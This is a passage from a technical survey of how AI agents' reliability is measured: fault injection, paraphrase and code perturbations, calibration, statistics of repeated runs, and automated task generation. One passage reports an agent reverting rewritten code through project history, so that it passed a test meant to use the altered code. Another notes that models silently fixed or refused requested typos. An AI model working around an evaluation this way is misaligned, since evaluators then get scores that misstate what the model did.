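Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed, but the published fault-injection code handles much of the recovery. After triggering a fault, it retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten outlasts all three retries, so an agent sees an error on roughly 2% of its calls. The near-perfect scores therefore show only that agents cope with occasional errors, and a service that is down for an hour would be a much harder test.

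Robustness to paraphrase varied much more. On τ-bench, most leading models handled reworded requests with little loss, but on GAIA the same kind of rewording lowered several models' accuracy considerably. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few tools to choose from, whereas a small misreading on the open web can lead to a different search, and later steps add to the error.

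Each robustness score is one average divided by another, capped at 1. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail three tasks it had passed and pass three it had failed, the agent still gets a perfect score, although its results changed on six tasks.

#### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the attempts to which it gives 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that passes 80% of its tasks and gives all of them 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person choose which results to check.

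Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it hardly changed and got worse in some of the newest models. These models have become better at estimating how often they fail without becoming better at recognizing which attempts failed. For an agent like B, no rating made before the attempt could separate successes from failures, since every task is equally likely to go wrong. The agent would have to notice the mistake during or after the attempt.

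Faulty answer keys distort these measures too. Agents looked more overconfident on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 clean ones, because wrong keys led to failing grades for work that the agents had done correctly and rated highly.

#### Two models compared

Princeton's online results include separate pages for *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*, which OpenAI released about four months apart. These are their scores on the clean airline tasks:

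| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so GPT-5.2's confidence ratings barely indicated which attempts had worked. Older models did worse. *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, the page for a 2024 model, lists a discrimination score of 0.421 and a fault robustness of 0.806.

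The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 rests on only 26 tasks, although it seems to fit the study's main finding, since accuracy rose by 19 points and outcome consistency by only 0.034. The figures match three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes, with 47 passes in 78 attempts for GPT-5.2 and 62 for GPT-5.5. If there were three runs, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so one task accounts for the whole difference in consistency.

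The safety figures show why Rabanser and colleagues keep them apart. GPT-5.5 has a high combined safety score of 0.962 but a harm score of only 0.400, which means its violations had an average severity of 0.6. A medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so at least one violation must have had the highest rating.

#### Limits of the study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and that a language model judged safety. They also warn that testing at a temperature of zero may overstate the consistency of agents that run at higher temperatures. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied no less at zero, but that DeepSWE-preview's accuracy with one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Testing at zero may therefore misstate what some agents can do.

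The choice of measures is debatable as well. An agent that knows two good ways to rebook a flight loses points for inconsistent actions. That may be right for a company that has to audit every step, but customers wouldn't care which way the agent used. The authors leave it to users to drop measures that don't suit their purpose, so the overall score is most useful as a starting point.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

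An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. Agents are still far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as A and B do.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. An agent that averages 95%, for example, can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81. On some benchmarks, agents have come close to 100% accuracy, as with the 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

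Better models can also improve results mainly by solving tasks more consistently. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of software failures, running each agent three times. When a stronger model replaced a weaker one, the share of cases that an agent solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, while the share it solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Similarly, the extra training of Qwen-3.8-27b raised its average success considerably but hardly changed its chance of solving a task at least once in 20 attempts.

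More capable agents are often more consistent, but results on GAIA show that this isn't always true, and a developer can't know without running the tasks again. An agent with a 95% success rate and evenly spread failures would complete the same task ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Princeton's summary page *Key Findings* says that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on its use. Moderate reliability may be enough if a person reviews everything the agent does, but a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures is unacceptable in unattended customer service.

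### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

By repeating runs, a tester can measure how well an agent does on a benchmark's tasks as precisely as they like. Repetition helps much less in estimating how well the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, because running 20 tasks a hundred times each still samples only 20 tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu express this with a formula for the variance (the squared standard error) of an agent's average score, as an estimate for the wider population of tasks:

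$$\text{Variance} = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{M \times N}$$

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and τ² measures how much the agent's true success rate p varies from task to task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second.

In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 points. The agent's success rate on the wider population of tasks could plausibly lie between 34% and 63%, a range too wide for choosing between two similar agents.

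Running 50 tasks five times each does not give 250 independent tests, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. On GAIA it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model. With five runs per task, the standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of runs by 1 plus 4 times the correlation, so the 250 runs would be equivalent to between 61 and 113 independent tests.

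Agent A's 250 runs provide only as much information as 50 independent runs, because its results on repeats of the same task have a correlation of 1. Agent B's correlation is 0, so all 250 of its runs count. The more consistent an agent is, the less a tester learns from repeating a task. A sensible plan is to repeat each task a few times, estimate the correlation, and use the remaining runs on new tasks if it is high.

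### What a clean record can rule out

Some failures are too rare to show up in a few hundred runs. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A 1% failure rate would still mean about 100 failures a day for a shop with 10,000 daily conversations.

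As a rule of thumb, after n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. To show that an agent deletes a customer's records less than once in 10,000 conversations, a tester would need about 30,000 failure-free runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to confirm this way.

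The usual formula for the standard error is misleading when an agent has never failed. It gives zero, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't establish a true failure rate of zero.

The 300 runs also have to be independent. If they consist of 60 tasks run five times each, a record of no failures shows that the agent handles those 60 tasks well, but it could still fail every time on up to 5% of similar tasks.

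### What more generated tasks add

More tasks would remedy most of these problems, and a generator can produce thousands. But they reduce the error only in estimating performance on the population the generator draws from. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds on 20% of one kind of task and 80% of another. If three-quarters of the test tasks are of the harder kind, the agent scores 35%. If real customers bring the opposite mix, it will succeed 65% of the time. Generating more tasks in the same proportions would make the 35% estimate more precise but no closer to 65%.

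Generated tasks can be clustered, like repeated runs. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, an agent that can't repair a particular fault will fail every task that includes it. The amount of evidence the 2,285 generated tasks provide about new kinds of phone trouble is therefore much closer to that of 15 independent tests, one for each group of faults, than to that of 2,285.

All of these calculations assume that the agent stays the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. That evidence can become invalid when the model, the prompt or a tool changes. A company that rewords its refund policy after 300 runs without a failure would have to test the affected tasks again before relying on the 1% limit.

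## Changing the wording, the tools and the environment

Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary when the task stays the same. In real use, however, customers often word the same request differently, companies rename database fields, and services briefly stop responding. Testers imitate this by changing a trusted task in ways that should not affect the correct outcome. A program can make most of these changes, which turns one hand-written task into dozens of tests.

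### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Software testers came up with the idea in the 1990s for programs whose correct output nobody knows. Someone testing a sine function may not know the sine of 0.7 to ten decimal places, but they know the function has a bug if it returns different values for 0.7 and π − 0.7.

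*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies this idea to agents. One of its tasks asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a certain day for a passenger called Bob. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and the checker tests whether Bob has a confirmed booking on the cheaper one. If the request asks for the "least expensive" flight instead, the agent may call different tools and write a different reply, but it should make the same booking, so the original checker still works. Other changes should alter the outcome predictably. For example, if the tester swaps the two prices, the agent should book the other flight.

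This makes the oracle problem much smaller, because a person works out the correct outcome once and the answer for every variation follows from it. A relation can help even when nobody knows the correct outcome. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that tests language models on unlabelled text by comparing a model's answers to two versions of the same input. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, although two matching answers can both be wrong. The comparison is less reliable for agents, because their results often vary between runs of the same task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports experiments in which two runs of an unchanged task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

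The main kinds of change can all be applied to the τ-bench task in which Yusuf Rossi exchanges a keyboard and a thermostat:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I want to exchange two items" becomes "Could I swap a couple of things?" |
| Renamed identifiers | The exchange tool gets an internal code name |
| Shifted dates | The order, the delivery and the conversation all move forward by three weeks, and so do any dates in the expected database |
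| Added distractors | Rossi mentions a lamp that he is happy with |
| Reordered or renamed data fields | The product list gives the price before the color, or labels it "unit cost" |
| Injected faults | The exchange tool times out, reports too many requests (a rate limit), or returns a reply that breaks off halfway |

A fault-injection program intercepts an agent's call to a tool and returns an error or an altered reply. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a tool's real replies, then reruns the agent with one of them altered, so a developer can add a safeguard and test it against exactly the same fault. On the weakest of the five agents tested, automatic retries raised success after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date information, that agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever the safeguard.

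### ReliabilityBench

Gupta combines repetition, perturbation and faults in a single quantity, which the paper calls a reliability surface:

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \text{average pass}^{\wedge}k \text{ over tasks, at perturbation strength } \varepsilon \text{ and fault rate } \lambda$$

At ε = 0.1, a program substitutes synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions in a request. At ε = 0.2, it also adds irrelevant details and corrections partway through, and fully paraphrases the request. The experiments run either with no faults (λ = 0) or with faults in 17.5% of tool calls (λ = 0.2).

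The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds written reflection on failures. The main experiments took 960 runs, and a comparison of fault types took another 320. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. Among the faults tested, success was lowest under rate limits, at 93.8%, compared with 96.3% under a mixture of faults and 98.8% under timeouts.

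The fall of 8.8 points amounts to only 14 runs out of 160, and all 160 used the same 20 tasks. Out of 80 runs for each fault type, agents passed 75 with rate limits, 77 with mixed faults and 79 with timeouts. These differences are too small to rank the faults. The surface has only six combinations of ε and λ, with two attempts at each task. Gupta advises developers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but the experiments include no production data.

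Tasks that take more calls are also more likely to meet a fault, because the fault rate applies to each call. Scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 calls and travel tasks 5.4. At 17.5% per call, about a third of scheduling runs would meet at least one fault, compared with almost two-thirds of travel runs. A steeper fall on travel tasks could therefore come from their length alone.

### Coding agents

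In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code around 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without changing what it does. For each version, their program picks three of 14 transformations at random. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as renaming a variable, while others are stranger, such as adding an unused method named after a term in the bug report. The researchers tested four models in each of two harnesses. Each of the eight resulting agents attempted each original task 20 times and 20 rewritten versions of it once each, for 17,280 runs in total.

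Success fell in 13 of the 16 comparisons across the two benchmarks. Six of the falls were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The effect is therefore real but small. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the harness mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. A model that lost little in one setting often lost much more in another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, and 5.2 points with the harness OpenCode, the most. Costs rose more consistently than failures. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs became more expensive for all eight agents, by up to 23%.

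In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made harsher changes to SWE-bench Verified and found a much larger effect. They routed the links between files through chains of extra files, renamed the file that needed repair and put near-copies beside it, and moved fixed values into separate data files. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The software still does the same things, but its code is badly organized, and a human developer would probably take longer to repair it too. The 17-point fall therefore reflects both the models' fragility and the extra difficulty of the tasks. Other test developers add decoys and uncooperative users specifically to make tasks harder.

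Rewritten code can also reveal contamination, since a model that has memorized a repair may fail when the surrounding code looks different. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes program repair experiments in which drops in performance correlated with signs that the model had memorized the code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) generates a new equivalent version of the code for every run.

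### Web agents

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on every task in seven settings. They scored the share of checkpoints that an agent reached, such as opening the right page or filling in a form correctly. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Setting | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|
| Original site | 53.9% |
| Redundant and disguised elements in the page's code | 49.9% |
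| Clicks and text entries that fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46.2% |
| Elements resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | 26.2% |

Computer science students reached every checkpoint in every setting, in about seven to ten steps on average, which is good evidence that the changed tasks were still solvable. With unannounced double clicks, the agents used about 91 of their 100 permitted steps on average, so many agents probably ran out of steps.

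*SCAFFOLD* (2026) reports much smaller effects on the older benchmark WebArena. Its experiments added delays of up to three seconds before each action, shuffled labels in the page's code that users never see, and repeated the whole test a week later. The paper's own agent lost at most 2.1 points and two others lost 3.6 to 4.4. Unlike a double-click rule, none of these changes affects what a user has to do.

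### Tool-using agents

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of change to 199 single requests and tested 21 models, most of them small. Typos and rewording lowered each model's score by less than five points on average. Returning an error for the first tool call lowered scores by about 30 points, and misleading tool names or descriptions lowered them by about 40. The models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost.

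*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) found a similar order in 15,456 results from seven models. Success averaged 97.9% on unchanged tasks and 91.8% with altered tool names and descriptions. It fell to 77.3% when requests were vague, distracting or conflicting, 68.8% when faults occurred during execution, and 45.5% when tools returned damaged replies. Changing tool names did much less harm here than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, probably because those experiments also added a competing tool with a tempting name.

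The same pattern appears in longer tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, disturbed the customers' instructions and the tools' replies in τ²-bench and other benchmarks. Across 24 models, accuracy fell by about a fifth on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy on τ²-bench fell from 81% to 72% with disturbed instructions and to 61% with disturbed tool replies. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can use general knowledge to work out what a garbled request meant, but not to reconstruct a missing database record.

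Agents also respond much better to faults that produce an error message. Kraishan injected one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks, with six models and 1,920 runs in all. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the runs with no fault, so some of the detections in faulty runs were probably false alarms that coincided with a real fault. Instructing the agents to check each result made no difference.

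How long a fault lasts also seems to matter. Kraishan's faults happened once and then cleared. Only a missing tool clearly reduced an agent's chance of reaching its usual final state, to 39.9%, compared with 63.3% agreement between unchanged runs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used faults that mostly persisted for the rest of the run. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although the agents still finished more than 90% of their runs.

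Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Iannillo and colleagues found that a model with 120 billion parameters kept no more of its score than one with 20 billion, and Zhou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size between 8 and 32 billion. These are small models by current standards. Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models kept nearly all their accuracy, but under much milder faults.

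### Whether a drop is more than noise

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in their original form and 73 after a change, with one run of each. The two totals hide which tasks switched:

| | Passed after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 68 | 12 |
| **Failed before** | 5 | 15 |

The 83 tasks with the same result both times give no sign of whether the change helped or hurt. If it had no effect, each of the other 17 was equally likely to switch in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5:

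$$p = 2 \times \sum_{i=12}^{17} \binom{17}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{17} \approx 0.14$$

This is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the seven-point fall may be noise. But 100 tasks are too few to rule out a real fall of that size, so the result doesn't show that the agent is robust. If the agent had failed seven tasks it previously solved and newly solved none, the fall would again be seven points, but p would be about 0.016. A reader who sees only the two averages can't tell these cases apart.

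If 200 different tasks gave the same proportions (24 broken and 10 newly solved), p would drop to about 0.02. Two paraphrases of each of the original 100 tasks would be less informative than 200 different tasks, for the same reason that repeated runs are. A tester who injects faults should give both agents the same faults at the same steps, so that neither has an easier run by luck.

The test applies to the whole set of 12 tasks, so it can't show which ones the change broke. Finding those takes many runs of each task. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, three tasks fell by nearly 40 points each, accounting for about two-thirds of the overall 6.7-point fall. A developer whose work resembles those tasks would want to know whether the drops are real. But even with 20 runs before the change and 20 after, only swings of about 25 points or more can be distinguished from chance on a single task.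 Just 14 of the 432 combinations of task and agent showed a significant difference, fewer than the roughly 20 that could do so by chance.

### When the correct outcome changes too

A metamorphic relation is reliable only if the correct outcome after the change is known. Zhou and colleagues used one language model to reword requests and tool descriptions, and another to check a sample. Most rewordings kept their meaning, but one changed the description of a setting from "standard deviation" to "variance measure". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that follows the new description and enters 9 instead of 3 fails the test.

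Generators can also change too little. When Zhou and colleagues asked stronger models to add typos, the models tended to silently correct the text or refuse, so they used an older model instead. If they had missed this, their tests would have overstated how well agents handle typos.

Damage to tool replies can make the original answer impossible to recover. Zheng and colleagues asked a reviewer whether it could be recovered, at least partly, from replies with missing evidence. The reviewer found that it could in all 20 cases of light damage, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy ones. They conclude that the tasks were not systematically unsolvable, but that is hard to accept for the heavy cases, where the seven models together solved only one in 48. An agent that admits it can't tell is behaving well in such cases, but the checker fails it because it accepts only the original answer.

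Checkers can also penalize a sensible response to an error. Zhou and colleagues expect the agent to repeat the correct call after every fault, even when permission is denied, which Zheng and colleagues class as usually not worth retrying. One injected error is a message that a parameter is no longer valid. An agent that drops the parameter in response will probably fail, because the scorer still compares its call with the original answer.

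### Faults at unrealistic rates

Zhou and colleagues inject a fault into the first call of every fault test, and 35% of actions fail in StressWeb. Failure rates this high reveal weaknesses in few runs, but the resulting scores don't predict everyday performance. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.9% on Zhou and colleagues' unchanged requests and 27.6 points lower when the first call always failed. If only 2% of real requests hit such a fault, the average loss would be about half a point.

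There are few measurements of how often calls fail in real systems. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog, draws on records from more than a thousand Datadog customers. In February 2026, 5% of their calls to language models failed, and rate limits caused 60% of the errors. In March, 2% of calls failed, and rate limits caused almost a third of the errors. These figures cover calls to models, so they are only a rough guide to how often agents' tools fail. Failures also come in bursts, because agents that hit a limit retry and add to the load. A test that spreads faults evenly over its calls can therefore match the monthly average without reproducing an hour in which every call fails.

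Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions in public software projects, and 91.3% of the faults they injected were permanent. Because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps happening than one that disappears when they try again, the researchers describe the mix as a stress test and make no claim about how often such faults occur. Wang and colleagues tuned their disturbances to lower a reference model's performance as much as possible, so the average fall they report is closer to what would happen in bad conditions than in typical ones.

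### Faults in the original task

Every version of a task keeps the original checker, including its mistakes. For example, if a τ-bench customer asks for something forbidden, an agent that does nothing passes all 20 paraphrases and looks perfectly robust. Rewriting the surrounding code also won't help an agent guess a function name that hidden tests require but the description never mentions.

Some of these errors cancel out when a tester compares scores before and after a change, but they also make the difference look smaller. If 20 of the 100 tasks in the example above give the same result whatever the agent does, the seven-point fall came entirely from the other 80, where the score fell by almost nine points.

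An agent can also undo a rewrite of the code. In one run that Mahmud and colleagues examined, an agent looked through the project's history, saw that the latest update had made the code strange, and restored the earlier version before starting its repair. Such a run counts as a success on rewritten code even though the agent worked on the original. Agents restored the original so often when rewrites were extensive that the researchers limited how many files some transformations could change.

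Perturbation adds little coverage, either, since none of a thousand rewordings of an exchange request asks for a refund.

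## Generating tasks from tool sequences, and measuring coverage

TASTE automatically generates tasks from sequences of tool calls, so that agents can be tested on new kinds of request. Human authors usually think of a customer's story first and then work out which tools the agent will need. Keren and colleagues argue that this explores only the few tool combinations an author thinks of, so TASTE selects the combinations first and then generates the story. They used it to build τ^c-Bench, which extends τ²-Bench and has the same number of tasks in each domain: 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom.

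### Sampling tool sequences

A tool sequence is an ordered list of tool names without arguments. For example, "get user details, get reservation details, cancel reservation" doesn't specify which reservation to cancel. Most random sequences make no sense, for example because they cancel a reservation that the agent never looked up. TASTE learns to avoid these by repeatedly generating a sequence, using a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) to judge whether a realistic conversation could lead to it, and adjusting its statistics based on the result.

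The statistics are two tables that count runs of three consecutive tools. One table, C⁺, covers plausible sequences and the other, C⁻, implausible ones. When the model rejects a sequence, it also identifies the calls at fault, and only runs that end in those calls go into C⁻. From each table, TASTE calculates a score for a tool t, given the two tools before it, which form the context c:

$$S^{\pm}(t \mid c) = \frac{C^{\pm}(c,t) + 0.1}{\text{total count for } c + 0.1 \times \text{number of tools}}$$

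This is roughly how often t has followed c. The 0.1 keeps the score above zero for combinations that haven't come up yet. TASTE then picks the next tool with a probability proportional to the ratio of the two scores, raised to a power T:

$$P(t \mid c) \propto \left(\frac{S^{+}(t \mid c)}{S^{-}(t \mid c)}\right)^{T}$$

The full formula also raises S⁻ to an adjustable power, which is 1 in the experiments. The sampler therefore favors tools that often follow the context in plausible sequences and rarely do in implausible ones. Suppose the last two calls looked up a reservation and canceled it, and each table holds 20 continuations. Looking up another reservation came next 8 times in plausible sequences and once in implausible ones, while changing the flights came next once in plausible sequences and 8 times in implausible ones. The ratio is 8.1/1.1, or about 7.4, for the lookup and 1.1/8.1,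 or about 0.14, for the flight change. With T at 1, the sampler is 54 times as likely to choose the lookup as the flight change. With T at 1.5, the setting for the final batch of sequences, it is about 400 times as likely. During training, T starts at 3 and falls toward 1, so the sampler follows successful patterns closely at first and varies them more later.

After 3,000 attempts in the airline domain, Gemini 3 Flash rated 86.7% of the sampled sequences plausible, compared with 6.7% when every tool was equally likely and 16.7% when the sampler started from the existing tasks' sequences without further training. All three figures are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each may be based on as few as 30 sequences. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge used to train the sampler, so the 86.7% measures how well the sampler learned to produce sequences that this model rates as plausible. An airline employee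 might rate them differently.

### Choosing representative sequences

The trained sampler produces 2,000 different sequences per domain, far more than the benchmark needs. TASTE sorts them into 50 or 114 clusters of similar sequences and keeps each cluster's medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. The clustering starts with provisional medoids and assigns every sequence to the nearest one. It then recomputes each cluster's medoid and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

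The distance between two sequences is a *weighted edit distance*, the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and replacements of tools that turn one sequence into the other. An insertion or deletion has a weight of 1. Replacing a tool that reads data with one that changes data, or the reverse, also has a weight of 1. If both tools read data or both change it, the replacement has a weight of 0.66, or 0.33 if their names begin with the same word. For example, replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights has a weight of 0.33, while replacing a booking with a cancellation has a weight of 0.66. Keren and colleagues found that an unweighted distance, which treats these two replacements the same, put sequences with quite different purposes in the same cluster.

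### Writing the customer and the database

A language model then invents a customer whose requests would make each sequence necessary, and a second call to the model creates the database records. Halfway through one airline sequence of ten calls, the agent lists every airport and then looks up the customer's profile again. To explain these steps, the model invented Liam Cohen, a Gold member with two reservations. Cohen moves a delayed flight, asks which airports the airline serves to plan a future vacation, and has the agent recheck his membership before adding two bags. He then asks about flights from Seattle and finally requests $50 for the delay. In a retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the third time because she supposedly closed it by accident.

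All of this could happen, but the conversations have the shape they do because a sampler picked the tools.

### Checking that a task can be solved

Simple rules check that the records exist and that the reference solution runs, and a language model checks for conflicts with the company's policy. An agent then attempts the task with the reference solution's tool calls as hints. The calls are shuffled, and about 30% of the arguments in each are hidden. For instance, the agent may see that it has to send a certificate, but not the amount. It has to get the missing details from the simulated customer or the database. If the agent fails, TASTE repairs or rewrites the task, and after repeated failures it moves on to another sequence from the same cluster.

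Keren and colleagues tested this check on hand-written τ²-Bench tasks, using earlier corrections to tell which were faulty. Its precision, the share of accepted tasks that were sound, was 1.0 for airline and 0.97 for retail. Its recall, the share of sound tasks it accepted, was 0.75 for airline and 0.83 for retail. Rejecting sound tasks mostly wastes money, although it could remove some of the hardest ones.

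The precision is high partly because most of these tasks were sound to begin with. Only 8 of the 50 airline tasks and 9 of the 86 retail tasks were faulty, so accepting every task would have given a precision of 0.84 for airline and 0.90 for retail. The retail figures imply that the check accepted about two of the nine faulty tasks. If half of a generator's tasks were faulty, a check that accepted sound and faulty tasks at the same rates would have a precision of only about 0.79. Nine faulty tasks are too few to estimate this well, and a model's mistakes may not resemble a human author's.

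The check is also limited by its use of hints. It shows that an agent can reach the expected database, but a careful agent without hints might reasonably do something else. Keren and colleagues also read all 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved and judged every one valid. This is good evidence that those tasks weren't broken, but the other 263 depend on the automated checks.

### Making the tasks harder

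The first version of each task has a cooperative customer who explains everything step by step. In the last stage, Gemini 3 Pro rewrites the customer to mislead the agent and adds decoys to the database. Its instructions are to make every database change a possible point of failure. It draws on a human-written list of tactics, such as withholding information, misstating facts and demanding something the policy forbids.

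In the harder version, Cohen no longer supplies his reservation numbers. He has a second booking to the New York area that the agent could confuse with the right one, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, claims to be a Platinum member, and demands $150 instead of $50. The correct outcome stays the same, and the instructions require customers to give in eventually when the agent sticks to the facts. If a harder version fails the solvability check, TASTE tries a milder one and, if necessary, keeps the original.

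Sampling and clustering cost about $10 per domain, and each task cost about $2.50 to write, check and harden. The total for all 278 tasks was $725.

### Measuring the variety of tool sequences

Keren and colleagues measure coverage with three statistics. The first is the average weighted edit distance between tasks. The second is the *type-token ratio*, which linguists use to measure how varied a text's vocabulary is, and which here is the number of different runs of tools divided by the total number of runs. The third is *tool-frequency entropy*, which is 1 when a suite uses all tools equally often and 0 when it uses only one.

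Two test suites can contain the same number of pairs of neighboring tools but different numbers of distinct pairs. For example, with tools A, B, C and D, the sequences ABC, ABC and ABD contain six pairs (AB, BC, AB, BC, AB, BD), of which three are distinct. The sequences ABC, CAD and DBA also contain six pairs (AB, BC, CA, AD, DB, BA), and all six are distinct.

| Measure | ABC, ABC, ABD | ABC, CAD, DBA |
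|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio for pairs | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Average edit distance, if every edit costs 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Tool-frequency entropy | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Entropy hardly distinguishes the suites because it ignores the order of the tools. A suite that repeated the tool sequence ABCD a hundred times would get the maximum score of 1.

In the real suites, all three measures rose in every domain. The type-token ratio here is an average over runs of two to six tools:

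| Measure, τ²-Bench → τ^c-Bench | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Average weighted edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
| Tool-frequency entropy | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
| Calls per reference solution | 2.84 → 11.36 | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.53 → 6.50 |

The largest gains, 111% in type-token ratio and 124% in edit distance, are in the airline domain, where the sequences also became four times as long. Length alone raises the edit distance, since longer sequences have more places to differ. The edit distance fell in all three domains when divided by the average number of calls. Length affects the type-token ratio less consistently. Long runs of tools rarely repeat, but the number of possible pairs is limited, so pairs repeat more often in longer sequences. In the retail domain,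 the ratio for pairs fell from 0.15 to 0.12 even though the number of different pairs rose from 65 to 127.

The old reference solutions also leave out some of the lookups that agents make. When Keren and colleagues replaced them with the shortest successful run of each task, the airline edit distance rose from 5.20 to 8.34.

Keren and colleagues held length constant in one comparison, asking GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline sequences directly and having TASTE's sampler produce 100 of the same lengths. TASTE's sequences had a much higher type-token ratio (0.84 compared with 0.49) and a slightly higher edit distance (3.51 compared with 3.34), but lower entropy. So the sampler adds variety beyond length, mostly in how it combines tools. In this comparison, they didn't assess whether the sequences were plausible.

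All three measures also leave out an important kind of variety, the range of rules that tasks test. If one customer asks for a forbidden refund and another asks for a forbidden change of passengers, the agent should look up each reservation and refuse. These tasks test different rules but can have identical tool sequences. Many of the original airline tasks involve refusals, which probably accounts for some of their apparent sameness.

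*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) measures coverage by policy rules instead. A language model reads each task and lists the rules that the customer's request would break, and a rule counts as covered if at least three tasks challenge it. On the airline tasks of τ³-Bench, the corrected successor to τ²-Bench, coverage was 31% with one model as judge and 46% with another. Koren and colleagues point out that this is in the range of their weaker generated suites, which small Llama models helped to write. But those suites had 100 tasks, while τ³-Bench has only 50 airline tasks and so fewer chances to challenge each rule three times.

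### Whether the drop in scores reveals saturation

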